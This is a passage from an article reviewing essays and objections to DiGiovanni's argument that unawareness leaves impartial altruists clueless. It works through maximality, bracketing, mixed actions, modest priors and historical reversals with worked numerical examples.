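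In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that the maximality rule gives outliers too much influence. One distribution that ranks the actions differently can turn a clear preference into no preference, even though its inclusion in the set may be arbitrary. Vinding prefers rules under which the preference changes gradually. One option is to divide the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one action is worth between 4 and 10 and another between 3 and 7, the midpoints are 7 and 5, and the score is 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4. A score above 1 means the ranges don't overlap.

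Jesse Clifton, the third judge, found the idea interesting but doubted that the boundaries of the set are clear enough to use it. In the first illustration, the range from −2 to 3 has a midpoint of 0.5, which favours acting. If the second future could be as bad as −30, the range would be −4 to 3 and the midpoint would be −0.5. The rule's result changes less abruptly than maximality's, but the sign of the midpoint can still depend on an arbitrary endpoint.

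### Reasons to prefer an action anyway

Other critics reject the first premise, arguing that a weak chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. DiGiovanni replies that the premise requires only some expectation about the ideal answer, not knowledge of it. The chess player has such an expectation, because experience shows that protecting the king tends to help.

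Some critics suggest comparing only the reasons people have identified. For example, there is good evidence that malaria nets save children's lives, and there may be no equally strong reason to spend the money on something else. DiGiovanni agrees that such reasons exist but denies that they settle which action is better overall. Saving lives also affects population, economic growth and farming, and people have identified these effects too, though only coarsely.

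People still have to choose, and economists have argued that those who can't rank their options are open to exploitation. Suppose someone has A and can't rank it against B. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. Each swap is permissible on its own, but together they leave the person worse off. DiGiovanni replies that the person can refuse the second swap, since nothing in their preferences obliges them to accept it. Having to choose also doesn't show that either option has better consequences.

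*Bracketing* is a more systematic proposal, in which people base their decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. Suppose an action takes 1 from Ann, gives 10 to either Bob or Carl, and takes 5 from the other, and nobody has any idea which of them will gain. The effects on Bob and on Carl are each undetermined, but the total effect is certain to be 10 − 5 − 1 = 4. "Top-down" bracketing uses the total effect on the largest group for which it is clear, here all three people, and so favours the action. "Bottom-up" bracketing considers the effect on each person separately and counts only those that are clear. Only Ann's loss is clear, so bottom-up bracketing opposes the action.

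An essay that shared second prize defended the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Mogensen objected that the result depends on how we pick out individuals. If we call whoever gains 10 "Lucky" and whoever loses 5 "Unlucky", the effects on both are clear, and the same method favours the action. DiGiovanni found the case fairly persuasive but doubted that the bottom-up version would guide real choices. A donation to prevent malaria, for instance, is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it isn't clear how to balance the two.

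In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise values but argues that they can still rule out some actions when there are more than two options. Suppose nobody knows anything about a coin's bias, and the options are $100 if it lands heads, $100 if it lands tails, and $30 for certain. Neither bet has an expected payoff above $30 for every possible bias. But someone who flips a second, fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the bias is, so taking the $30 is a mistake. Impartial altruists could therefore be justified in rejecting some actions even when they can't rank the rest.

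Such actions are harder to find in practice. Thornley proposed comparing an action with variants on either side of it, but conceded after publication that this test doesn't work. In the example, a guaranteed $50 would never be the single best option, yet no mixture of the bets beats it. Thornley also recommends choosing actions that are uniquely best under at least one distribution. Clifton considers this very weak support, because the same action may be terrible under another distribution.

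### Ignoring unawareness

A pragmatic response is to ignore the problem, on the grounds that if DiGiovanni is right, altruists lose nothing by acting as if the argument were wrong. DiGiovanni replies that they do lose something if they ignore other values that could have guided them. DiGiovanni adds that "ignoring" unawareness could mean concentrating on near-term effects or making a best guess about everything, and these approaches may lead to very different actions.

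To say more precisely what to ignore, defenders of the pragmatic response suggest starting with a prior on which most actions make only a modest difference to total welfare. Suppose the prior for an action's value is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative estimate of 1,000, with a standard error of 1,000, then raises the expected value to only about 0.001. A well-supported estimate of 1, with a standard error of 0.5, raises it to 0.8. An altruist with this prior would mostly follow robust evidence about near-term effects.

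They argue for such a prior on the grounds that no prior is uniquely correct, and some, like Carnap's equal weights, make learning impossible. A reasoner might reasonably prefer a prior that allows learning from evidence. But examining Carnap's last patient can show whether a prior worked, whereas nobody can check an action's total effect on the far future. Also, the fact that a modest prior is useful for making decisions is not evidence that the effects are modest.

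*The learning trap* (2026) turns the pragmatic argument into a simulation, comparing a Bayesian agent that acts on precise guesses with agents that use imprecise ones, including one that sticks with the status quo whenever it can't compare its options. DiGiovanni, replying to a model in which agents explore unfamiliar options and later exploit what they have learned, granted that exploring is worthwhile if there is enough time. But nobody knows how much time there is, and the exploration itself could do harm.

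### How coarse is our understanding?

The third premise is partly empirical. Finer categories soon become too numerous to manage, and each still contains very different worlds. DiGiovanni also appeals to past discoveries that reversed people's judgments. The example suggested in *AMA* is persuading people to eat less beef. This looks good for animals until one considers that people may replace beef with meat from smaller animals, which means more animals are farmed.

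A questioner replied that animal advocates had discussed this effect for years, so those who overlooked its importance had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni counts many such cases as coarse awareness, since people may know that a plan could backfire without understanding exactly how. This makes the historical evidence harder to assess, because almost any serious misjudgment could be described this way.

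Some actions may be exceptions. The benefits of education, for instance, might tend to last because it helps people notice and correct mistakes, and because even selfish people have reasons to prevent catastrophes. But education also helps people develop dangerous technologies, so its defenders need to show that its good effects outweigh the bad ones over the whole future.

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) looks for the point at which comparisons become arbitrary. Buhler starts with an idealised case in which pressing a button would prevent a certain catastrophe and do nothing else, so an altruist seems justified in pressing it. Buhler then suggests making the case gradually more realistic by adding uncertainty and ways the action could backfire. If no step clearly removes the justification, it becomes less obvious that comparisons are arbitrary in every real choice. Buhler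 acknowledges that this doesn't refute the intended version of the argument, which concerns the choices people actually face.

DiGiovanni leaves open whether the problem is permanent. With far more evidence and better models of the universe, people might be able to compare some actions, but those models would have to capture an extremely complex set of causes and still be usable. Advanced AI might help, but information about causally disconnected parts of the universe could remain out of reach.
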